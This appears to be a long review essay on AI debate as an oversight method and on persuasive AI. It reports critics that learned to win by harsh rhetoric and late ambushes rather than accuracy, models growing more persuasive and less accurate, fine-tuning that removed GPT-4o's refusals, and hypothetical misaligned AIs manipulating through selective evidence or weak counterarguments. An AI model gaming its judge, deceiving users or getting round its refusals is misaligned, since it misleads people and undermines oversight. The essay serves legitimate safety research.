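| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Mainly Qwen3.6-35B |
| Tasks | Hard competition maths | Easier competition maths | Programming, grid puzzles, formal proofs |
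| Private reasoning | Yes, with no set limit | Yes, but short | None |

In the forum experiment, the proposer became more accurate with a critic than without one. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotive language. When the critic spoke twice, it often began by agreeing that the solution looked correct and then attacked it in its closing speech, when the proposer could no longer answer.

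The proposer could still learn from such a judge if correct solutions lost less often than wrong ones. If the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, for example, a correct solution still earns five times as much reward on average. If the critic had succeeded equally often against correct and wrong solutions, that difference in reward would have disappeared, as it seems to have done in Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits.

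The published curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic. Another difference, according to Kenton and colleagues, is that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems and judge the solutions before training began. They think this is why the researchers restricted the length of its reasoning. Some of the later improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that restriction. The critic had little left to learn about finding errors, so it could gain mainly by becoming more forceful.

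### Choosing the most damaging critique

Arcadia Alignment tested whether a critic has to become better at winning or an ordinary critic is enough. For each of 28 questions, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. The judge scored every complete exchange. This took about 52,500 calls to the debating model per question, at a cost of roughly $500.

With all the scores in hand, the researchers could calculate what would happen under any amount of selection. If they rank $N$ outputs from worst (1) to best ($N$) and a player picks the best of $n$ random draws, it ends up with the output ranked $r$ with probability

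$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

A player that draws one of 50 solutions at random gets the top-ranked one 2% of the time, or 18% of the time if it picks the best of ten draws. The researchers first applied the formula to the critic, ranking its critiques by how much they lowered the judge's opinion of a solution. They then ranked the solutions by how well they withstood the chosen critiques.

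Without a critic, stronger selection made programming solutions more convincing to the judge but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. Having the critic choose its most damaging critiques barely changed accuracy further on any of the three kinds of task. Replies raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, and selecting the most effective replies added little.

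The effect of selection varied by question. On five of the ten programming questions, selection helped because it picked out critiques that gave a specific input on which the program seemed to fail. On another, even the strongest critique gave no such input, and selection made the result worse.

In one of the successful cases, a program had to predict how long a random walk takes to visit every point on a small network. An unsuccessful critique tested several inputs and wrongly concluded that the program handled them all. The most damaging critique used three points in a line, with the walk starting in the middle. The program's answer was 6, and the critique gave the correct answer as 4. The judge's estimated probability that the program was right fell to zero after this critique, compared with 59% after the unsuccessful one.

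The program was wrong, but the critique also contained a mistake. The first step reaches one end, and reaching the other takes four more steps on average, so the correct answer is 5. The judge had to answer in one word, without reasoning, so it couldn't have worked this out step by step. It reached the right verdict by trusting a confident but mistaken calculation. The critique was selected for its effect on the judge, and a false counterexample to a correct program might have had the same effect.

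### Does the critic have to learn?

Arcadia Alignment calls its evidence on critic selection inconclusive. Small benefits would be hard to detect with so few questions, and a stronger critic might matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary one. A follow-up analysis suggests that extra critiques help mainly because averaging over them gives a steadier estimate of a solution's quality. Looking for the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions when the proposer could reply.

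In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that using a critic that didn't learn alongside the proposer was no better than using no critic, and sometimes worse. They conclude that training the two together is essential. This appears to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's result, but the proposers in the two studies were under very different pressure. Selection treats each question separately, so a proposer can't carry a trick from one problem to the next. Over a long training run, a proposer can learn what a fixed critic tends to miss and exploit it repeatedly. A critic that also learns has a chance to catch up.

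The critics in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs may also have been different models from the proposer, and better or worse at finding errors. Nobody has yet trained proposers on the same tasks against both a fixed critic and a learning critic that start with equal ability. This comparison would show whether the critic has to keep learning. To find out what it has to learn, researchers would also need to record whether its objections became more accurate or only more convincing.

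## What happens when a persuasive model has no opponent?

When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, it learned to fool the judge. A person who asks a chatbot for advice is in a similar position to that judge, because nobody argues against the model. Debate researchers have studied this situation mainly as a baseline. Dishonest human consultants often fooled the judges in Michael and colleagues' study, and the judges in Khan and colleagues' study became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. But those judges were choosing between two answers about a story they couldn't read, unlike most people who talk to a chatbot. Persuasion researchers have tested models without an opponent more directly, on politics, science and conspiracy theories.

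### More persuasive and less accurate

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers told 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

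The researchers then wrote eight sets of instructions to make the models more persuasive, each based on a different strategy, such as storytelling or giving facts and evidence. They also trained a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This resembles Khan and colleagues' best-of-$N$ sampling, except that the model choosing the replies had learned from real changes in people's opinions.

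Additional training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions raised it by as much as 27%. The most persuasive instruction was to give facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the instruction only to be as persuasive as possible.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from these conversations. Its ratings of a sample closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

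| Change to the model | Effect on persuasiveness | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | No significant change | +4.89 points |

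Telling a model to use facts could also make its claims less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, models made an estimated 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30.0% (about seven) were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16.0% (about one) were inaccurate.

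The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Across the whole study, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The errors look like a by-product of making many claims quickly. Still, the model faced no penalty for them, whereas in a debate the opponent can try to win by exposing a false claim.

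### Listeners did not notice the false claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that listeners catch these errors themselves. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

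Models in these experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the message length and writing speed of champion human debaters, the number fell to about 12, and the models were no more persuasive than coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. With so few groups, these correlations can't establish that making more claims persuades people, but they give no indication that listeners discounted the false ones.

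Experiments on conspiracy beliefs also suggest that models persuade mostly through apparent evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model that argued against conspiracy theories was much less effective when it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. When the researchers removed the instruction to persuade but let the model provide relevant facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.62 points, about as much as in the ordinary version.

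A lone model seems to influence people mostly by presenting information, as a good debater does, so it is harder to separate useful persuasion from harmful persuasion by removing rhetoric. In a debate, however, the opponent has a reason to check the information.

### Advisers that were wrong every time

Political questions often have no agreed right answer, so changes in political opinion often can't show whether persuasion brings people closer to the truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with agreed right answers. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball.

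Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. The adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. It built up a record of good or bad advice over the first four conversations, and in the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. In the first three experiments, the participants were students and the adviser was GPT-4.5. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, while others never learned the right answers.

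| Experiment | Did participants learn the right answers? | Persuaded by an adviser that had always been right | Persuaded by an adviser that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

People learned to distrust a bad adviser only when somebody told them the right answers. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no significant difference to whether they believed the fifth. Participants in the second experiment estimated that the worst advisers had made more errors than the best ones, but they followed both equally often.

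The percentages are lower in the third experiment because each participant had already answered the last question correctly, with 95% confidence on average, before the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Half of the participants saw only a one-line message stating the adviser's answer. That message persuaded 17% of people on the last question, while a conversation persuaded 42%. Much of the adviser's influence therefore came from what it said in support of its answer.

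A good record also made false advice more persuasive. In the first experiment, advisers that had been right four times persuaded people of a false answer 96% of the time, although this figure comes from only 24 conversations. An assistant that is usually right may therefore be especially convincing when it is wrong.

### When the truth had an advantage

Jones and colleagues tested whether true answers were easier to defend by combining 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and the model's record could not distort the comparison. The model persuaded people 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong.

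Nearly all of this truth advantage came from people who were already confident. The researchers estimate it at about one percentage point for someone 50% sure of their answer and 17 points for someone 90% sure. Confident people who were right were much harder to mislead, probably because they knew enough to spot a bad argument. But people tend to ask for advice when they are unsure. In this study, participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

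In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. All listeners learned the right answers after each conversation, and the final questions were ones they had answered confidently.

| Adviser | Persuaded when the adviser was right | Persuaded when the adviser was wrong | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points |
| Human | 65% | 33% | 32 points |

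The model had a smaller truth advantage than the human advisers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The human advisers' larger advantage came mostly from those who had to argue against their own initial answer. They succeeded 74% of the time when the answer they defended was true and 26% when it was false. People may find it hard to defend something they know to be false.

Some of the models' advantage may reflect the same reluctance to lie that complicates assigned-side debates. Across the experiments, the models conceded in 8.0% of conversations where they had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they had to defend a right one. When the researchers excluded conversations with concessions, the overall truth advantage shrank to just short of statistical significance, but the link with confidence remained.

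Each adviser was right in about half of the final conversations, so the formula for a consultancy judge's accuracy applies here too. It gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.78+1-0.63)\approx 58\%$$

for people who talked to GPT-5 and 66% for those who talked to a human adviser. The more persuasive adviser left its listeners less accurate, as in Khan and colleagues' consultancies.

### What an opponent would add

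An opponent can challenge a false claim and supply evidence that the first speaker left out. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much each might matter. The researchers asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false.

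GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects. Arguing for the truth was more effective only at producing very large changes. With the version without safeguards, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from a theory, compared with 7% who moved that far towards one.

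The researchers then told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for conspiracy theories, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. It remained about as effective at arguing against them. Much of the false side's influence therefore depended on claims that an informed opponent could have challenged.

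This seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that fabrication did not make political arguments more persuasive. The difference in topics may explain this. Both sides of a political issue can usually find true facts in their favour, but a model arguing that the government controls people with aircraft trails has few true facts to cite.

The remaining 4.6 points may come partly from the false claims that were left and partly from selective use of evidence. A speaker can mislead people with true statements by leaving out context. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on an online forum, argues that a hostile AI might rarely need to lie, because it could highlight some evidence and ignore the rest. Checking each sentence of such an argument would reveal no false statements, but an opponent with access to the same evidence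 could point out what was missing.

Jones and colleagues found that only 1.4% of their advisers' conversations contained a misleading statement without an outright false one. But they had explicitly allowed the models to lie, so the models had little reason to avoid false statements. A model that had learned to avoid them might rely more on selecting which facts to present. It would be harder to monitor, since the researchers who read the transcripts agreed less often about which statements were misleading than about any other feature they recorded.

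An opponent who doesn't respond to the argument provides little of this protection. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, for example, nobody answered the manipulation.

### Could users hear both sides?

If the missing opponent is the problem, companies could add one by showing users an opposing argument. The closest test is in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with two opposed advisers than with one. The benefit was largest for people who began with less than 40% confidence in their answer. They were right 76.7% of the time with two advisers and 56.4% with one. Those who began with the right answer abandoned it 11.8% of the time with two advisers and 40.7% with one. An opponent thus helped most among people with little confidence, the group in which Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage for a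 lone adviser.

Two advisers also gave people a better sense of when they were right. The researchers measured this with the Brier score,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is a person's confidence in their answer and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. People who had heard one adviser would have scored better by saying 50% every time.

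These results make opposing arguments look promising for contested factual claims, but ordinary use differs from the experiment. Participants were paid and spent about 11 minutes on each claim. Many users want a quick answer and may not read a second argument.

The lone adviser in the study was also wrong about half the time, which made an opponent especially valuable. If an assistant is usually right, an opponent that has to disagree will mostly defend wrong answers and may lead users to reject correct ones, as happened to judges in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiment. An opponent that could agree with the assistant, like Elasky and colleagues' critic, would avoid some of this harm.

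Someone also has to write the opposing argument. If the assistant writes it and is dishonest, it can choose weak objections. In an example from the forum essay, a politician asks an AI for the evidence against the AI's own claim and receives the worst counterarguments available. Another company's model might do better, but it would have to see the conversation, know the relevant evidence and be willing to object. According to the essay, these conditions probably would not hold by default, and people who see two AI systems disagree might distrust both or believe the one they already prefer.

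An opposing argument may still work if it comes later. Costello and colleagues had a model argue for a conspiracy theory to participants, then had another copy of the model rebut its false claims. In the experiment with the unrestricted model, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation with the standard GPT-4o, then fell to 10% after the correction. But the researchers told participants that the first model had misled them, and the correction followed immediately. Ordinary users would not be told this and might never learn that they needed a correction.

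A general warning would be easier to provide but is probably a poor substitute. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. That model was arguing against conspiracy theories, so ignoring the warning did people no harm. If they responded the same way to a dishonest model, the warning would give them little protection.

### From debates to deployed assistants

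In Khan and colleagues' experiments, more persuasive models helped judges only when an opponent answered them, so the debate results are no evidence that making an assistant more persuasive will leave its users better informed. The consultancy results, where a model argues without an opponent, apply more directly and suggest that users would end up less well informed.

But consultancy with assigned sides is a pessimistic model of ordinary use, because an assistant usually gives the answer it considers best. Some models also refuse to argue for falsehoods. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories.

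If an assistant is right often enough, its persuasiveness can help people even without an opponent. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a quiz in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people who had incentives to persuade. The model made participants more accurate when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones.

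Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment gives a rough idea of how often an adviser would need to be right. Suppose it is right in a share $q$ of its disagreements with users. A listener would then end up with the right answer with probability

$$0.78q+0.37(1-q)$$

after talking to GPT-5, and $0.65q+0.67(1-q)$ after talking to a human adviser. The two are equal when $q$ is about 0.7. If both advisers were right in 90% of disagreements, GPT-5's listeners would be right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for the human advisers' listeners. If both were right only half of the time, GPT-5's listeners would do worse. The estimates come from just 263 conversations, and an assistant that chose its own answers might persuade people at different rates.

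Debate could still benefit users indirectly by training an assistant to give better answers, as it did modestly in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment. But training a model to win debates may also make it more convincing when it is wrong. Before releasing a debate-trained model, a developer would need separate evidence of what it does when people hear only its side.

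## Which limits on persuasion would weaken debate, and which would not?

A developer worried about how a debate-trained model will affect its users could limit how persuasive the model is before releasing it. The effect on debate depends on whether the limit weakens the debater with the right answer, the debater with the wrong answer, or both.

Khan and colleagues' ratings can be used to quantify this. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is rated 1200 when it defends right answers and 1000 when it defends wrong ones. Under the Elo formula, that 200-point gap means a judge picks the right answer in 76% of debates between two copies of the model. A limit on persuasion could change the ratings in several ways.

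| Effect of the limit | Right side | Wrong side | Judge's accuracy | A limit that might do this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1200 | 1000 | 76% | |
| Both sides lose 150 points | 1050 | 850 | 76% | A ban on flattery, if both sides relied on it equally |
| The right side loses more | 1050 | 950 | 64% | A word limit too tight for a full explanation |
| Only the right side loses | 1000 | 1000 | 50% | A refusal to defend an answer that sounds harmful but is true |
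| Only the wrong side loses | 1200 | 800 | 91% | An automatic check on quotations |

If a model lost 150 rating points both when arguing for the correct answer and when arguing for the incorrect one, it would win only about a third of its debates against the original model, but the judge would be right as often as before. Making models less persuasive therefore doesn't always make debate less accurate. This is a problem for the third premise of the argument from debate, that limits on persuasion would make models worse debaters.

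Real limits are unlikely to weaken both sides equally. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, debaters with lower ratings also had smaller gaps, so a limit that made a model less capable in general would probably make judges less accurate. A limit on particular tactics could make them more accurate. A developer can't tell these effects apart from the model's overall rating. The last two limits in the table both lower the average of the two ratings by 100 points, but one reduces the judge to guessing and the other raises accuracy to 91%. The developer would have to run debates on questions with known answers, with and without the limit, and compare how much it weakens each side.

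### Weakening only the wrong side

Weakening only the wrong side would be ideal, but an overseer who needs a debate doesn't know which side that is. The model may have that information, though. Models with honesty training sometimes concede or argue half-heartedly when they have to defend a claim they would otherwise judge false.

Suppose this reluctance costs a debater 200 points whenever it defends the answer it disbelieves. If the model's belief is correct, the wrong side loses the points and the judge is right 91% of the time. If the model is mistaken, the right side loses them and the judge can only guess. For a model that is right on a share $p$ of questions, the judge's accuracy is

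$$0.91p+0.50(1-p).$$

This is higher than the original 76% once the model is right more than about 63% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the judge would be 87% accurate. But if the model were honest enough to hold back when defending a falsehood, the developer could ask it for the answer directly and be right 90% of the time. Relying on a model's reluctance to lie also gives no protection against a model that is willing to lie.

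The rules of a debate can weaken the wrong side even when nobody knows which side is wrong. Khan and colleagues checked both debaters' quotations in the same way, but the check hinders a debater more if they need to invent evidence. When they removed it, the judge became less accurate. A rule that applies equally to both sides can also do more harm to the honest one. Irving and colleagues suspected that a rule in their digit experiment did this.

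Rules inside the protocol leave the model unchanged, so developers can tighten or drop them for each kind of question, as Kenton and colleagues did when they tried several word limits. But these rules don't protect users, because a model that can't invent quotations in a debate may still invent them in ordinary chats.

### Refusing to persuade

Released models already have some limits on persuasion. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested how often models refuse to persuade people of harmful things. They used 600 statements in six categories, which covered harmless facts and opinions, controversial views, conspiracy theories, arguments for weakening human control of AI, and statements that nearly everyone would consider harmful, such as encouragement to commit murder or torture.

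The researchers told each model to persuade a user of one of these statements. A second model played the user, who started with little or no belief in the statement, and a third decided whether each message was an attempt to persuade. On a sample of messages, the third model's judgments matched those of human raters 84% of the time. The test measures whether a model tries to persuade, so it doesn't show whether anybody would have been convinced.

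All of the models tried to persuade the user of the harmless statements, but they differed widely on the harmful ones. GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of 100 harmful topics, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Its developers had apparently trained it to refuse to help with a crime, but not to refuse to persuade someone else to commit one.

Training can close this gap. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) reported the most extreme cases to Google and found that a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme acts (*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*). Their follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the harmful topics.

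By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro attempted it on almost all of them, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its rate was about 90% when it reasoned briefly and about 25% when it reasoned at length. All three companies have since released newer models, so these results are better evidence of what training can achieve than of how current products behave.

### Could such a model still take an assigned side?

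Refusing to argue for murder would rarely matter in a debate about a proof or a computer program. But debate with assigned sides also requires a model to defend harmless falsehoods, which the test didn't include. Its harmless claims were true, such as that light travels faster than sound. The tested category closest to harmless falsehoods was conspiracy theories. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for these, or for undermining human control, 15% to 20% of the time, whereas earlier models almost never refused. GPT-5.2 refused far more often in Costello and colleagues' experiment.

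If this reluctance spread to false statements in general, the model could no longer defend a wrong answer on request. Developers could still use proposer-critic debate, but they would have to drop the assigned-side experiments that show how a judge copes with a determined liar, or run them with a different model.

Refusals to argue about human control could interfere with oversight itself. One statement in the test was that the user should grant the model root access, or complete control over a computer system. An overseer might well want a debate about such a request from an AI agent. A debater's refusal to argue for the request does little harm if the request is dangerous, but if there is a good reason for it, the judge hears only the case against. A refusal based on the topic applies in both situations, so it can weaken the side that is right.

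### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, lists some "red-line principles" for every use of those models. Under one of them, OpenAI will not allow "targeted or scaled" exclusion or manipulation. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged.

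Under the new version, models should still approach questions objectively. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it thinks the person wants to hear it. This rule suits debate because an instruction to defend one answer is an explicit request, and a critic that follows the rule would not change sides to please the judge, which the models in Carro and colleagues' experiment often did.

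Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is more detailed. Claude may change people's beliefs by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations, making well-reasoned arguments, or appealing to emotions in ways that are accurate and relevant. It must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, or create false impressions, even through true statements or selective emphasis.

Anthropic applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions. Otherwise, the ban on false impressions would prevent Claude from defending a wrong answer in a debate. A persuasive essay written at a user's request is a "performative assertion", because both sides know that it may not express Claude's own view. Assigned-side debate seems to fall under the same exception, provided that the judge knows the debaters were given their sides. A proposer that chooses its own answer is speaking sincerely, so the rules would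 apply to it in full and require the honesty that debate is already meant to encourage.

The exception makes more sense for false claims than for manipulation. A judge who knows that a debater is defending an assigned answer can discount its claims, but may still be swayed by jargon or flattery. Debate would work better if models still avoided such tactics in that role. The constitution doesn't specify whether Claude should avoid them there.

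These rules restrict how models use their ability to persuade but don't remove it. They also describe intended behaviour, which training achieves only partly. *SpecEval* (2025) compared models' responses with their developers' published rules, focusing on cases where the same model wrote and judged the responses. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse at avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time. Both are old models, and having a model grade its own behaviour may inflate its score.

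### Testing for persuasion

Developers can also measure how persuasive a model is before deciding what to restrict. Google tests its models for manipulation under its Frontier Safety Framework. Kowal and colleagues report that Google found Gemini 3 Pro more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, but saw no evidence that it manipulated more effectively. Kowal and colleagues are less reassured, because the odds that the model would change someone's belief had roughly doubled on average since Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the test was too small to rule out chance.

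In April 2025, OpenAI changed how its safety framework treats persuasion. Fortune (2025) quoted the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who called it a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service, partly because the risk is hard to evaluate before release.

Relying on terms of service would weaken debate least, since a company can forbid customers to run propaganda campaigns without changing its debaters. But the terms deter only people who fear losing their accounts, and they don't stop a model from manipulating people on its own initiative.

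### Penalising manipulation

Training a model to avoid manipulation would be an ideal compromise if it removed tricks and kept relevant reasons, but the two are often hard to tell apart. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives the selective use of facts as an example.

Selecting facts is a large part of what debaters do. With 150 words to explain a story, the honest debater has to leave out nearly everything, and it keeps what supports its answer. A classifier that penalised one-sided selection would therefore penalise both debaters. It might even hurt the honest debater more, if that debater had to surround its decisive sentence with qualifications.

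Penalties are safer for debate when they target something that doesn't depend on a debater's choice of evidence, such as an invented quotation, which is false whoever uses it. Removing capital letters used for emphasis and claims that an argument is irrefutable should also disadvantage the honest side little, because they add nothing a judge could check. Selective evidence is better left for the opponent to challenge.

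### Removing the ability altogether

Refusals leave a model's ability to persuade intact, and Kowal and colleagues showed how easily the refusals can be removed. They gave GPT-4o a small amount of extra training designed to get round OpenAI's safeguards. Before this, it refused between 9% and 39% of the time, depending on the type of harm. Afterwards it refused at most 2% of the time and argued for nearly everything.

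A serious argument for going further than refusals is that a model secretly working against its developers would ignore rules about manipulation whenever breaking them was useful. Only removing its ability to manipulate would stop it, and that would protect the judge in a debate as well as the public.

Reducing a model's general persuasiveness would be hard to do without damaging debate. Anthropic found in 2024 that each new generation of its models wrote more persuasive arguments than the last, among both its small and large models. This suggests that persuasiveness grows with general ability. A model that knows a lot, reasons well and writes clearly will be persuasive even if nobody trained it to be, and removing those strengths would take away what the honest debater relies on.

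A narrower limit would remove only the model's knowledge of psychological tricks. But a debater has to understand false dilemmas to explain to the judge why its opponent's argument is one. If both debaters lost this knowledge, neither could use such tricks deliberately. Training could still reward tricks by accident, since a trick can work even if the debater using it doesn't understand it, and the opponent would then be less able to expose the trick.

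### Keeping a separate debater

The fourth premise of the argument from debate is that developers could not suppress the harmful uses of persuasion without also losing the useful ones. The obvious way to avoid that loss is to keep a persuasive model in the laboratory and release a more restrained one.

A company can most easily limit persuasion without weakening debate when it uses debate to check finished work. If two in-house models debate whether a third model's code is safe, the third model never has to argue, so the company can limit that model's persuasion as much as it likes. This is harder when the company uses debate for training, because the model that learned to debate is also the one that answers the public.

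The company could still release the proposer and keep the critic. Kenton and colleagues trained one model for both roles, but separate models are possible. But if the company limited the proposer's persuasion during training, the proposer would face a stronger critic. In the invented example, losing 200 points would cut the proposer's win rate from 76% to 50% when it was right and from 24% to 9% when it was wrong. The proposer could still learn, because right answers would still earn more reward than wrong ones, but the difference in win rates would shrink from 52 percentage points to 41.

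Limiting the critic instead would have the same effect on that difference. The proposer would win 91% of the time when right and 50% when wrong. But the judge would then approve half of the wrong answers, whereas limiting the proposer leads the judge to reject half of the right ones. If only one of them can be fully persuasive, the critic is usually the safer choice.

The developer could also train a separate, fresh model to imitate the opening answers of a debate-trained proposer. The new model would never be rewarded for winning an argument. It might still copy habits such as authoritative language, so the developer would need to filter the answers first. It is an open question how much of the benefit of debate the new model would keep.

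A debater kept in the lab still talks to people there, including the human judges it has learned to convince. UK AISI's safety case already treats an internal model's influence on staff as a separate risk. Confining the debater to the lab also fails as a safeguard if someone steals or publishes its weights.

### Deciding who may ask for persuasion

A company could instead use one model and decide who may tell it to persuade. OpenAI's 2025 rules rank instructions from highest to lowest authority: fixed "root" rules, OpenAI's system messages, instructions from developers who build on the model, users' requests, and default guidelines. An instruction can override anything below it.

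A limit's place in this order matters more to debate than how strict it sounds. If staying neutral is only a default, a researcher can switch it off by telling the model to argue for Bali. If it is a root rule, no instruction can switch it off, so outside researchers who rely on the company's models could not run debates. The company could still train a version without the rule.

Granting access by role works only if the company checks who is asking. The instructions in Kowal and colleagues' tests described the conversation as a research study on persuasion. When the researchers removed that description, along with a line urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, Gemini 3 Pro still attempted persuasion on 75% of the harmful topics. Anyone can claim to be doing research, so permission to persuade on sensitive topics is safer when it depends on a verified account, or on access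 to a different version of the model, than on a stated purpose.

### Does debate training make models more persuasive to users?

A separate debater is worthwhile only if debate training makes a model more dangerous to the people who use it. That is plausible, but the training experiments did not measure it. Kenton and colleagues and the earlier teams recorded judges' verdicts and the accuracy of answers, without testing the trained models on people who heard only one side.

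The closest evidence comes from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Its debaters' win rates were very similar when an untrained judge replaced the original one, so they had learned something that worked on more than one judge. But both judges were models that also heard an opposing debater.

Researchers could easily adapt Jones and colleagues' experiment with advisers to test directly how debate training affects a model's persuasiveness. They could have the model argue for assigned right and wrong answers in private conversations, before and after the training, and compare how often people came to agree. If training made the model more convincing only when it was right, the developer would have little reason to restrict it further. If training also made it more convincing when it was wrong, the developer would know how much to restrict the public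 version.

### The case for suppression

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) makes the case for holding persuasive AI back. She knew what debate required because she and Christiano had run debates between people. She worries mainly that it is much easier to train a model to persuade people than to explain things correctly. To train a persuasive model, a company only has to ask people whether the model convinced them. Barnes estimates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. Training a model to explain things correctly requires experts to check its explanations.

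Barnes fears that persuasive AI would help ideologies spread and keep their followers, until groups could no longer reason with one another or authoritarian governments became impossible to remove. She thinks there is probably a "point of no return", after which those who control the most persuasive systems could co-opt any effort to make AI truthful. She considers the threat perhaps a tenth as large as more familiar alignment failures, but still worth working on.

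An opponent in a laboratory debate does nothing to prevent this kind of harm, which would build up over millions of private conversations. But most of what Barnes recommends would not weaken debate. She wants AI companies to prohibit persuasive uses of their products, avoid training on simple customer feedback, and develop ways to tell manipulative systems from informative ones. She also wants them to make it easier to train systems to explain things correctly, which debate is one attempt to do.

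The recommendation that would conflict with debate is to avoid building anything too competent at persuasion. Barnes thought such restraint would be hard to achieve because so many people are excited about building powerful AI.

A more recent proposal on an online forum goes further. Its author wants AI to be unusually good at reaching correct conclusions and unusually bad at convincing people of incorrect ones. In this view, even a well-meaning AI is dangerous because it might settle on a mistaken moral philosophy and argue for it so effectively that humanity adopts it permanently. Having philosophers grade its arguments would not help, since the AI would learn to write whatever convinces philosophers.

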